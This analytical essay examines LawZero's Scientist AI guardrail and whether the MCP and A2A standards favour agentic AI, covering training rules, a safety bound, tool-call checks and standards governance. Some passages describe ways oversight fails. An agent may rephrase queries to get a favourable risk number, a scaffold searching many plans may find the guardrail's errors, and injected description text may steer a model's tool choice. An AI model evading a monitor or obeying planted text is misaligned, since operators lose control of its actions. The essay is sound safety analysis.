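The Predictor is a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is in a given context. It keeps no memory from one query to the next. For harder questions, it can work with a second model, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the answer. If the question is whether a flight will be late, one such statement might be "The incoming aircraft is already delayed". The Predictor also estimates how likely these statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them. A user can read the explanations along with the probability.

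Today's language models first learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people's goals, flattery and lies. For Scientist AI, software would first mark each record as either a fact (a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement) or a claim that somebody made. An advertisement for a miracle diet becomes "This company claimed in 2025 that the diet works". To explain why the company made the claim, the Predictor has to estimate, among other things, whether the diet works. A user can then ask whether the diet works, not just what people say about it. The 2026 paper specifies what this marking must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

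The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a starting assumption that favours simpler explanations. Each query has only one correct answer by this standard, so a perfectly trained Predictor could not choose an answer for its effects. A real Predictor would only approximate the target, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computing power.

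### Training that ignores consequences

The most important rule is that training must never reward a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. If a Predictor gives a bank a 60 per cent chance of failing, customers may read the forecast, withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewarded the forecast for coming true would favour Predictors whose forecasts cause the events they describe. Under the rule, each round of training uses a fixed set of past data, so the bank's failure can't affect the Predictor that made the forecast. Developers may add the failure to a later version's training data as an ordinary record.

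The rule also restricts how developers choose between versions. They couldn't release several Predictors and keep the one whose users were happiest, because that would select for pleasing people.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If publishing 60 per cent would start a run on the bank and raise the true risk to 90 per cent, 60 per cent is the wrong number to publish. There might be two forecasts that stay correct once people have read them, such as 5 per cent and 90 per cent. The scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the Predictor, selects between them rather than the Predictor, using written rules that people can audit. One rule might be to publish the forecast that leads to less harm.

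Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals and the means to act. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, even if it has a lot of information about chess. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence without the goals, and its only action is to return probabilities. The researchers argue that removing either the goals or the means to act would be enough to keep a system from being a dangerous agent, but the design restricts both in case one restriction fails.

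### What the safety argument covers

Training involves some chance, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Such a Predictor would underestimate harm in just the cases where that helped some harmful plan along. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits how likely this is:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in ten million.

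Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the conclusion depends on informal arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious plan needs many mistakes that fit together, and C to be modest because nothing in training rewards harm. Their example is a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. The calculation is only meant to show the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

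This reasoning is much less reassuring for harms that a single mistake can cause. One MCP call can delete a database or empty a bank account, and one bad estimate could be enough to let that call through. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover accidental one-off errors or deliberate misuse. The argument also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors.

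### As a tool that agents consult

Both papers describe Scientist AI's uses in general terms, so fitting it to MCP and A2A takes some inference. The simplest arrangement would put the Predictor behind an MCP server with one tool, perhaps called `estimate_probability`, that accepts a context and a statement. Once the Predictor existed, the server would take little work to build, and any MCP host could connect to it. An agent planning a trip could then ask how likely a flight was to be late before booking it.

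The Predictor would not replace the agent, which would still decide when to ask, how to phrase the question and whether to act on the answer. The agent could also rephrase a question until it got a number that suited its plan. The Predictor has no memory, so it couldn't detect this, but whoever ran the server could look for it in the logs.

In this arrangement Scientist AI complements agents. Better forecasts would make agents more useful, giving companies another reason to keep them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that people could also use Scientist AI to design weapons or propaganda. They proposed having a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

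### As a check on an agent's tool calls

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail on systems such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic essay from November 2026.

An MCP host is a convenient place for such a check, because all the agent's calls to servers pass through the host's code. The host's developer would add a step that holds each call until the Predictor has estimated its risk. A company with many agents could put the check in a network gateway instead. Somebody would also have to list the harms to check for, set the risk threshold and decide what happens when the guardrail blocks a call.

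Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and proposes to delete a folder of old invoices. The harm to avoid is "The company loses records that its auditors need". The Predictor estimates the probability of this harm as 0.02 if the call goes ahead and 0.005 if it doesn't, since a disk failure, for example, could also destroy the records.

The guardrail compares the two in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The excess caused by the call is

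ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.005 ÷ 0.995) ≈ −3.89 + 5.29 = 1.40

The deletion call makes the odds of harm about four times as high. The guardrail withholds a call when the excess reaches the threshold. A threshold of 1 lets the odds rise by a factor of up to 2.7, so it would block this call, while a threshold of 2 lets them rise by a factor of up to 7.4 and would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues define this rule for releasing a prediction, and applying it to a tool call is a small extension. It has an odd feature, though, because log-odds measure how much a risk grows in proportion to what it was before:

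| Risk without the call | Risk with the call | Excess log-odds | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 1.40 | Withheld |
| 0.001% | 0.004% | 1.39 | Withheld |
| 40% | 50% | 0.41 | Released |

The guardrail blocks a call that raises the chance of harm by three in 100,000, but allows one that raises it by ten in 100. The paper sets a minimum value for probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds, and a high enough minimum would also stop the guardrail from blocking calls over tiny risks. A company could deal with the last row by adding a separate limit on total risk.

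The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is true of the old invoices, which can stay where they are, but not of every task. If the agent tries to renew the company's fire insurance an hour before it expires, and the guardrail blocks the payment because it looks like fraud, the company will be left uninsured. For agents, the paper calls for a cautious default action when the guardrail rejects a proposal, which here might mean calling the finance director.

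Several calls that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose an agent makes five calls, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by a further 0.9. Each stays below a threshold of 1, but together they raise the probability of harm from 0.5 per cent to 31 per cent. One remedy is a risk budget for the whole job. A budget of 2 would let five calls add an average of 0.4 each. The paper mentions such budgets but leaves the details to later work.

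To estimate what a call will do, the Predictor needs information about the tool, and its main source may be a description written by an unvetted developer. Scientist AI is well suited to this because of how it treats claims. A read-only label would enter the context as "The developer claims that this tool changes nothing", and the Predictor would estimate how likely the claim is to be true. It would likewise treat an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation as something somebody wrote, with no special authority. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against such attacks, though their safety argument doesn't cover them.

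A guardrail can't evaluate plans it isn't capable enough to understand, so the 2025 paper requires it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It also can't check calls that never reach it. For example, a coding agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to delete the same folder without using MCP, so the company would have to restrict those commands too.

The agent still does the work, but the guardrail might replace the person who used to approve the agent's calls. If the guardrail works well, companies may give agents jobs they would otherwise have withheld. The 2025 paper lists enabling the safe deployment of agents among the guardrail's purposes. For this use, the spread of agents doesn't hinder Scientist AI, because companies could add a guardrail to each one.

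### Inside the host, choosing the calls

To displace the agent, a developer could replace its language model in the MCP host with the Predictor and a scaffold around it. The scaffold would list possible calls and use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one was to achieve what the user wanted. It would discard the calls that failed the guardrail's test, execute the remaining call with the highest estimated probability, add the result to the context and repeat the process.

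Suppose Ana has to be at a meeting in Lisbon by ten in the morning. With made-up numbers, the list might look like this:

| Possible call | Probability that Ana is on time | Excess log-odds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Book the 06:00 flight | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Book the 07:30 flight | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Book both, one of them in a colleague's name | 0.97 | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 1, the scaffold rejects the double booking, which might count as fraud, and books the 06:00 flight.

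Drawing up the list is hard because a tool's schema can specify that a flight number is needed, but not which flight numbers are worth trying, and an email tool would accept any text. The scaffold could ask an ordinary language model for suggestions. The 2026 paper allows for this, noting that a scaffold may consult both an untrusted agentic model and a guardrail. The old agent would then remain, but only to make suggestions.

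The Predictor might also be able to write the suggestions itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Predictor would retain enough information to reproduce a language model's guesses about the next word in a text, though they haven't tested this. The scaffold could therefore query the Predictor for what a skilled travel agent would do next, then carry it out. But the 2025 paper describes almost the same procedure as a way somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. In that example, a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and other software carries out the answers.

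So the scaffold in Ana's case is part of an agent, which pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. The combined system has all three things that make an agent dangerous: intelligence from the Predictor, the means to act from the MCP tools, and a goal from the rule for ranking calls. The 2026 paper accepts that a whole system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not.

The system would still differ from today's agents because its goal would be in code that anyone with access could read, and the Predictor itself would have no goal about whether Ana arrived. If hidden goals are the main danger of agents, this is a large improvement.

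It helps less when people state their goals badly. The ranking rule above does not include price, so it would choose a €2,000 seat over a €140 one to raise Ana's chances from 95 to 96 per cent. A programmer can add price to the rule but will not think of everything, and the guardrail catches only harms that somebody has listed.

Searching through many plans also makes the guardrail more likely to let a harmful one through. Suppose the Predictor misses the danger in 1 per cent of harmful plans. If a scaffold considers one harmful plan, the guardrail will almost certainly stop it. If it considers 1,000 harmful plans while looking for the most effective plan, about ten will pass. The scaffold may well choose one of the ten, because breaking the rules often works. The safety argument relies on dangerous errors being unlikely to coincide by chance, but a scaffold that ranks plans by their success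 can find those errors even if nobody intends it to.

### Jobs with fixed steps

A scaffold can use tools without pursuing a goal if a programmer decides the steps beforehand. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month could write a script that fetches each invoice and the matching order, then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that the two agree. The script pays the invoice if the probability is above 0.98 and otherwise sends it to a person. If 900 invoices pass with an average probability of 0.995, and the Predictor is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90 per cent chance happen nine times in ten, about four or five of those payments will be wrong.

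The company might otherwise have given this job to an agent. The script can use the same MCP servers, including the one that moves money, without planning. But somebody has to write the script, and rewrite it when the accounting system changes. That effort is worthwhile for 12,000 invoices a year, but not for one trip to Lisbon. An agent's main advantage is that it can attempt a job nobody has written a script for.

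Some work that seems to need an agent can also be divided between a Predictor and a person. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that probabilities are enough to design scientific experiments. Suppose a chemist has two equally likely explanations for why a battery loses its charge. The Predictor estimates that one test would come out positive half the time whichever explanation was true, so the result wouldn't help her tell which is right. Another test would come out positive 90 per cent of the time under the first explanation and 10 per cent under the second. A positive result from that test would make the first explanation 90 per cent likely. A short program can compare the tests and recommend one, and the chemist decides whether to run that test.

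### Behind an Agent Card

A provider could also write an A2A server for Scientist AI and publish an Agent Card for it, like the one for the flight-delay estimator. Scientist AI could then replace agents where clients now use them to estimate risks.

A non-agentic system may not return the same thing as the agent it replaces. Suppose a bank's software uses an agent to decide whether to lend a customer £20,000 for a year at 7 per cent, and the agent returns yes or no. Scientist AI would return a probability of default, say 4 per cent, and the bank would need a rule for turning this into a decision. If the bank usually loses half of a loan that goes bad, it can expect to lose £400 and to earn £1,344 in interest, so it should lend. A programmer could write the rule in a few lines, and the bank would have a clearer record of why it made the loan. But the bank would have to add the rule even if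 both systems comply with A2A.

The software that sent the request may still be an agent. A bank that uses an agent to handle its customers' applications from start to finish would have replaced only the risk assessment. To take over the whole job, the provider would have to put a goal-pursuing scaffold behind the card, and the client couldn't see that it had done so.

A2A also makes it easy for several services to work on the same job, and some of them could contain their own Predictors. The 2026 paper leaves open whether Predictors that are safe separately would still be safe together.

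### Could the replacement be a safer agent?

A company that wants its trips booked needs more than a list of probabilities. Bengio replies that developers can build agents from the Predictor. These agents would pursue goals only through explicit code, under a guardrail's control, rather than inside a network that nobody can read. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

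If this works, the protocols would hardly be an obstacle. The new agent could call the same MCP servers, accept whole jobs through A2A and use tools that are useless to a system that only answers questions. Companies could keep most of their procedures. They would still be using agents, but that might not matter if the new agents were safe.

Nobody can yet promise that agentic scaffolds would be safe. Bengio and colleagues list safety arguments for them as future work. For now, the mathematical argument covers only a version of Scientist AI that can't arrange Ana's trip.

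An agent built this way could also be less competitive than an ordinary one. An ordinary agent generates its next step directly, whereas the scaffold has to propose several steps and query the Predictor about each one. That takes more computing power per decision, although the Predictor's better judgement might offset this by reducing the number of steps needed. This would be easy to test once a Predictor is available.

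### Time and money

How soon Scientist AI arrives depends partly on which version LawZero builds. The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model, one of the most capable available, to work as a guardrail. The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch, which should give much stronger assurance. Bengio and colleagues pursue both because they don't know when agents will become dangerous and want the best available protection ready at any time.

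Adapting an existing language model would be quicker, but the result would lack much of the theoretical support. The 2026 argument requires a Predictor trained only on data marked as facts or claims, which rules out starting from a model that has already learned to imitate people. An adapted model could still be a useful guardrail, and according to the paper, experiments with one could provide evidence for the approach. But customers can't assume that the theorem applies to it.

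Cost is a problem because the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that when LawZero launched, Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Those models keep improving, so a guardrail has to become more capable too.

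Running the guardrail would also cost money. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls in a job and the company checks each one for three kinds of harm. Each check needs two probabilities, one with the call and one without, so the job takes 300 queries. If the system averages each answer over 20 sets of explanations, the job takes at least 6,000 queries. The company could save money by checking only the calls that change something, but it would then miss an agent that leaks private data by fetching a web page.

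LawZero started with $30 million according to TRT World, or $40 million according to Be Giant. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in further funding, which LawZero plans to spend on researchers, computing facilities in Canada and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported the full sum as secured, but the announcement gives it as a maximum. Even the full sum doesn't show that LawZero can match the leading models, because it has to pay for staff and offices as well as training.

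The 2026 paper also proposes ways to test its assumptions. Researchers could train many Predictors, group them by accuracy, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, while finding none would be weaker evidence because the search might have missed some. Researchers could also ask a Predictor, in several wordings, whether a statement is true and whether somebody claimed it, to check that it distinguishes between the two questions.

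LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. The demonstrations could show how well a guardrail detects harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones, but they will show little about whether a non-agentic system can replace an agent unless LawZero also tests the Predictor on jobs that agents do now. If the guardrail comes first, as planned, its first customers will be companies that already use agents and want to keep them.

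## Do the standards favour agents even when anyone may comply?

The standards favour agents somewhat, even though a non-agentic system can follow every rule. The most downloaded tools take actions, researchers use MCP servers to train agents, and tool descriptions leave out much of what a system needs to predict what a call will do. Much of this would probably have happened without MCP, because companies wanted agents anyway. Nearly all the evidence concerns MCP rather than A2A.

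### How many of the tools can a non-agentic system use?

The answer depends on how developers design their system. A system that only reads and analyses can use the perception and reasoning tools in Stein's data. These tools make up 64 per cent of published tools but 35 per cent of downloads.

A system with a script around it can also call narrow action tools, such as one that pays an invoice, if a programmer has fixed the steps. It would still struggle with general-purpose action tools, such as a browser. Excluding only those tools leaves about 57 per cent of downloads.

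| What the system may do | Published tools it can use | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Read and analyse | 64% | 35% |
| Also take actions fixed in advance | At least 86% | 57% |
| Also choose its own actions | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row describes a Predictor whose scaffold picks the actions, which makes the whole system an agent.

These shares can go into the earlier model of two rival systems, in which users slightly prefer the non-agentic one and each usable tool adds to a system's value. Suppose first that every tool adds the same amount. If the non-agentic system can use 64 per cent of tools, the agent wins once there are more than 55 tools. If it can use only 35 per cent, the agent wins once there are more than 30. If each extra tool instead adds less than the last, the non-agentic system always wins with 64 per cent. With 35 per cent, it loses when there are between 60 and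 483 tools and wins otherwise. About 177,000 public tools already exist, so on this more realistic assumption the non-agentic system wins even with the lower share.

But the model treats tools as interchangeable, and in real jobs they aren't. Suppose a job needs three tools, picked at random in proportion to downloads. A system that can use 35 per cent of tools has all three only 4 per cent of the time, and one that can use 57 per cent has them 19 per cent of the time. The tools a real job needs are less random, so the effect of missing some ranges from barely hindering market research to making a booking impossible.

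The share of downloads reflects what people who run agents wanted, so it is the better guide to what a company would lose by replacing its agent. The share of published tools is more relevant to someone building a new forecasting product, who has little use for a browser tool and can choose from everything developers have published.

Fewer tools are available than it seems, both to agents and to their rivals. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs, and only 195 worked. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted all 9,234 hosted servers in MCP's official registry and got a list of tools from 4,838 of them. Losing half the tools hardly changes the result above, because tens of thousands remain.

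A host that relied on labels to find safe tools would lose many more. One publisher supplied 45 per cent of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census and labelled every one. Of the remaining tools, between 26 and 53 per cent were labelled read-only, and 47 per cent had no labels. In Afsar's sample, each server labelled either all its tools or none. A company that wants a read-only system could therefore start with the servers that use labels and check the others by hand.

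### Practice for agents

Developers can also use MCP servers to train agents. They give a model a task, let it call the server's tools, and train it on the attempts that succeed. Since every server uses the same message format, adding another takes little new code.

Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues used this method to build *TOUCAN* (2025), a public collection of 1.5 million worked examples. They started with about 2,800 servers and kept the 495 that ran over the web, needed no credentials and passed a test of their tools. Five language models wrote tasks, and three models attempted them by calling the real tools. Software then removed attempts that broke set rules, and one of the three models that had attempted the tasks graded the rest for completeness and conciseness.

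Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on about 119,000 of the examples. The largest version's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use, rose from 61.7 to 70.5 per cent, level with the 70.3 scored by GPT-4.5 Preview, a larger OpenAI model. Gains on simulated customer service were mostly smaller, and the smallest version's score on telecoms support fell from 16.7 to 10.5 per cent.

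The trained models also improved on *MCP-Universe* (2025), a benchmark of 231 tasks on 11 real servers. Most of those servers were not in the training data, so the training seems to help with unfamiliar tools.

In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three kinds of work. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempt succeeds. They kept the same training software for all three and changed only the task specifications.

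| Work | How an attempt earns its reward | Success at the start | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | Hidden tests pass | 11% | 43% |
| Answering hard questions from the web | The answer matches a reference | 22% | 52% |
| Using simulated shops, banks and other applications | The application's data has changed as requested | 48% | 55% |

Luo and colleagues measured these rates during training, so they may overstate how well the model would do on new tasks.

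Practice matters because tools don't automatically help models. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) reports that giving six models automated access to MCP tools reduced their accuracy by 9.5 per cent on average. Newer models may do better, partly because developers have trained them on data on tool use.

A Predictor can't learn from servers in the same way, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for the effects of its outputs, and the rules for training Scientist AI forbid this. Each new server can therefore make agents better at their work, but a Predictor would have to learn from it by some other method.

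### Could the same records train a predictor?

Records of tool calls show what followed each call, so a Predictor could learn about consequences from a large collection of them. Bengio and colleagues separate facts from claims, and under their rule a record could establish as fact that a shop's server returned the words "Order placed". The existence of the order would remain a claim until somebody checked the shop's database.

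The software for training agents could provide that check. Luo and colleagues run many isolated copies of an application at once and inspect each copy's final state to decide the reward. Researchers could instead start two copies in the same state, make a call in one, and record what happens in both. A guardrail has to make the same comparison, with and without the call, to estimate how much harm the call would cause. The results would be acceptable training data for a Predictor if the researchers collected them before each round of training.

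Existing collections are poorly suited to training a Predictor. Xu and colleagues removed attempts in which a tool's response showed a failure. If a booking tool fails one time in five, a Predictor trained only on the successes would predict that it never fails. They also left out servers that need credentials, including those for GitHub and the note-taking service Notion, so the data contains little about what happens when a system changes somebody's private account.

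Some harms never appear in a server's records. An email tool can report that it sent a message, but not that the company lost a customer as a result. An agent can still earn its reward for sending the email, but a Predictor of harm would need data on what the customer did next.

Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, tested something close to a predictor of consequences. They gave agents a "world model" that generates a predicted response to a proposed tool call. The agent plans the whole job using these predicted responses, then carries out the plan with the real tools. They compared this agent with an ordinary one on 24 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark with 28 live servers.

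All the planned calls succeeded, compared with 78 per cent of the ordinary agent's. The best planning combination also had a higher overall score, 44.8 per cent against 36.1, because it chose tools and filled in their arguments more accurately. But the ordinary agent met more of the tasks' requirements, scoring 46.8 per cent against 31.4 to 38.5 for the planning agents. It often made a bad call, read the error and tried again. The planning agents could not revise a plan once they had started, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left that step out to save money. Planning could also cost more, since one combination processed about six times as much text as the ordinary agent.

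This is weak evidence about what a trained predictor could do. Two of the three world models were general language models not trained for prediction. The third, AWM-4B, did worse than both. Ganapavarapu and Patel describe it as purpose-built for MCP, but it seems to come from the AgentWorldModel project, which Luo and colleagues use as a set of simulated applications for training agents. AWM-4B may therefore have learned to act in those applications rather than to predict how they respond.

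*MCP-Persona* (2026) comes closer to learning from records. A language model reads recorded calls to personal applications, including failed ones, and writes Python programs that imitate the tools. Researchers use these programs to test agents. Xu and colleagues also plan to train a model to simulate tool responses so that training examples for agents are cheaper.

Researchers have begun to predict what tools will return, but these projects use the predictions to help agents. None trains a model to estimate the probability that a call will cause harm. The same data could support such a model, so its absence has more to do with what the developers wanted to build than with any limit in MCP.

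### Descriptions that win calls

A language model chooses a tool largely by its name and description, so developers who want their tools used have a reason to write both with the model in mind. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several servers did the same job, the one with the best description was chosen 72 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 20 per cent.

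They also varied one quality at a time, across ten kinds of server. Explaining clearly what a tool does and when to use it raised its chance of selection by 11.6 percentage points, while covering its parameters, return values and side effects raised it by 5.9. So a developer who wants more calls gains most by explaining when to use the tool, even though a system that predicts consequences most needs to know the side effects. The experiment used only GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

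Some descriptions get a tool called more often without giving any information about it. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), researchers added a sentence to a tool's description claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. Two models then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. Scientist AI should be harder to sway this way because it would treat the sentence as a claim by the developer, but nobody can test this until a Predictor exists.

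A host's developer can also change the wording easily. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) presents a method for renaming tools to suit the model that will use them. On one test, a small Llama model chose correctly between similar tools 65.7 per cent of the time with the new names, against 45.3 per cent with a rival method that rewrote the descriptions. The makers of a non-agentic system could adapt tools to their own model in the same way without asking the servers' developers, though rewording can't supply facts that those developers left out.

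Bundling several steps into one tool could be more of an obstacle. Suppose a travel server replaces its separate tools for finding, holding and buying a seat with a single `book_trip` tool. An agent booking a trip saves several calls, but a Predictor can no longer check the choice of flight before the money is spent.

The evidence that MCP encourages such bundles is thin. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) describes a way to compare agents' performance when the same simulated tools are divided more finely or more coarsely. Such a test can show which size suits agents, but not how many developers bundle their tools. The bug-fixing tasks that Luo and colleagues used are an extreme case of the problem, because the agent does everything through one tool that runs any command it types. A label on that tool can't show whether a command reads a file or deletes it, so a guardrail would have to examine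 every command.

### What a careful caller lacks

To predict what a tool call will do, a system needs to know what must be true beforehand, what the call will change and whether anyone can reverse the change. Trofimov and Novikov examine what happens when tools don't provide this information.

In one of their examples, an agent has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight, which is non-refundable. A tool that gave a price without booking, or one that held a seat for an hour, would have prevented this.

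In another case, a system tries to pay an invoice and the connection fails before the server replies. If the system pays again, the supplier may be paid twice. If it assumes the first payment worked, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may get back money it never sent. To choose safely, it needs a way to check whether the first payment went through, or a unique reference that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated payment.

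MCP's standard labels cover very little of this:

| What the caller needs to know | Standard label |
|---|---|
| Is it safe to repeat the call? | `idempotentHint`, though it gives no reference to attach |
| Did a call with no reply take effect? | None |
| What must be true before the call can work? | None |
| Can the caller preview or hold the result? | None |
| How can someone undo the call, and at what cost? | None, though `destructiveHint` warns that it may destroy something |
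| Who will see the result before it is final? | None |

As Trofimov and Novikov point out, MCP's Tasks feature, now an extension, partly fills one gap. A client with a task's identifier can check later whether the task has finished. But if the connection fails before the identifier arrives, the client still can't tell whether a payment it requested went through. Cancelling a task also doesn't undo what it has already done.

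Developers make little use of the existing labels. Only 13 per cent of the 98,291 tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census carry the destructive label where it applies, which is on tools that are not read-only.

Descriptions could fill the gap, but often don't. Wang and colleagues studied 10,831 servers and counted 773 cases where the description omitted side effects and 931 where it omitted behaviour. They counted with a language model, so the figures are approximate. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 7 per cent of 1,856 tools had descriptions with security guidance, and 234 declared an output schema, which a scaffold needs to read the result without a language model.

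The information in a tool's description may also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that hosts check whether a tool's description matches its code before letting a model use the tool.

Agents lack this information too, and an agent can make a duplicate payment as easily as a script can. But an agent can make up for some gaps by trying a call and reading the error, as the ordinary agent in Ganapavarapu and Patel's experiment did. This works well for a search with a misspelt city but badly for a payment. A system that has to estimate the risk before it acts can't learn from errors this way. If a guardrail can't tell whether a payment is reversible, it may have to block many harmless payments to stop a few bad ones.

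MCP does let developers provide what is missing. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an MCP server for Blocksworld, a simple simulated world in which a program stacks blocks. The description of each action lists its preconditions and effects, and a tool called `verify_plan` checks a whole sequence of moves without making any of them. A Predictor could use such a server easily. Writing one for a bank is harder because a bank's rules are longer and other people's actions can change the result. The developer also has to decide that the extra work is worthwhile.

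### What would have happened without MCP?

The strongest evidence that the standards favour agents concerns training. Xu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured models before and after practice on MCP tools and found gains on most tests. MCP's contribution is to make that practice easier, since researchers had already trained models on other interfaces. One 2023 collection, ToolLLM, covered more than 16,000 of them. Several newer systems also train agents without MCP, though users have to write code to connect each tool. Without the protocol, agents would probably have had less varied practice, but they would still have had a head start over predictors of harm.

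Studies of MCP servers agree that labels and descriptions leave out a lot, but none compares an agent with a non-agentic system on the same tools. MCP also has no standard way for a tool's developer to declare how to undo a payment. Demand for agents doesn't explain this gap, since agents need that information too, and the protocol's designers are more responsible for it than for the others. Still, MCP provides four standard labels, while unrelated APIs would have none in common, so the protocol is a handicap only compared with a better one.

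The stock of tools is the weakest evidence that the standards favour agents, despite the large samples. Stein's shares are reasonably well measured, but estimating how much the existing tools disadvantage a new system requires assumptions about what each tool is worth and what the new system may do. Demand also explains much of the pattern. Programming accounts for 58 per cent of the text that models process on OpenRouter, and computing work for about 52 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude through its API. Developers evidently want AI for software work across several channels, although some of that traffic may involve MCP.

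*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) more directly compares agents that could only operate a computer through its screen with agents that also had MCP tools. In one test that allowed 50 steps, the tools raised a model's accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, to 27.2 per cent, and reduced the steps it needed by about 11 on average. Agents benefit from ready-made functions, but to find out how much of that benefit comes from MCP, researchers would have to give the same agents the same functions through ordinary APIs.

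## Who can change the standards, and what could they change?

Two Anthropic employees have the final say over MCP, and a foundation led by eight companies hosts both MCP and A2A, but anyone may propose a change. The changes that would help a non-agentic system most are largely ones that cautious users of agents also want. Some of these changes are already in draft, but MCP's maintainers had accepted none of them by late October 2026.

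### Who decides what goes into MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, maintainers look after parts of the project, such as one programming library. Six core maintainers vote on changes to the specification and can overrule the maintainers. The two lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. They have no term limit, and the rules give them the half-joking open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

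The lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP, and Den Delimarsky, who came to Anthropic from Microsoft and took up the post in April 2026. The announcement of Delimarsky's appointment also named Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a core maintainer, partly for her experience of what the protocol needs "inside production agent runtimes" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Seats in the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) leadership belong to individuals rather than their employers. This rule is meant to prevent capture by any single organisation, according to the proposal that set up the system. It protects the protocol less well against capture by an industry. Bucknall and colleagues found that in October 2026 all of MCP's leaders worked for the eight companies that lead the foundation.

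If LawZero wanted a new field in MCP, it would write a Specification Enhancement Proposal and seek sponsorship from the core maintainers or a working group on a particular topic. According to the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant, though its author can revive it later. If LawZero found a sponsor, the core maintainers would decide whether to accept the idea. Someone would then have to build a working version before the proposal became final.

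### Eight companies and everyone else

Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI, Google and other companies, and gave it MCP in December 2025. A2A joined in August 2026. The foundation's board controls the budget and reviews new projects, but MCP's lead maintainers kept their powers over the specification.

Members pay for a tier, which determines how much say they have. Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation with others under the Linux Foundation, including the one for PyTorch, software for building AI models.

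| Tier | Agentic AI Foundation's board | Its technical committee | PyTorch Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | One seat between them | None | One seat per 3 members |
| Silver | None | None | One seat per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Associate | None | None | One seat between them |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows only eight, so a ninth company can't buy a platinum membership. For three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto amendments to the charter, including one to raise this limit. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the limit nor the vetoes in the comparable foundations. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, and one core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

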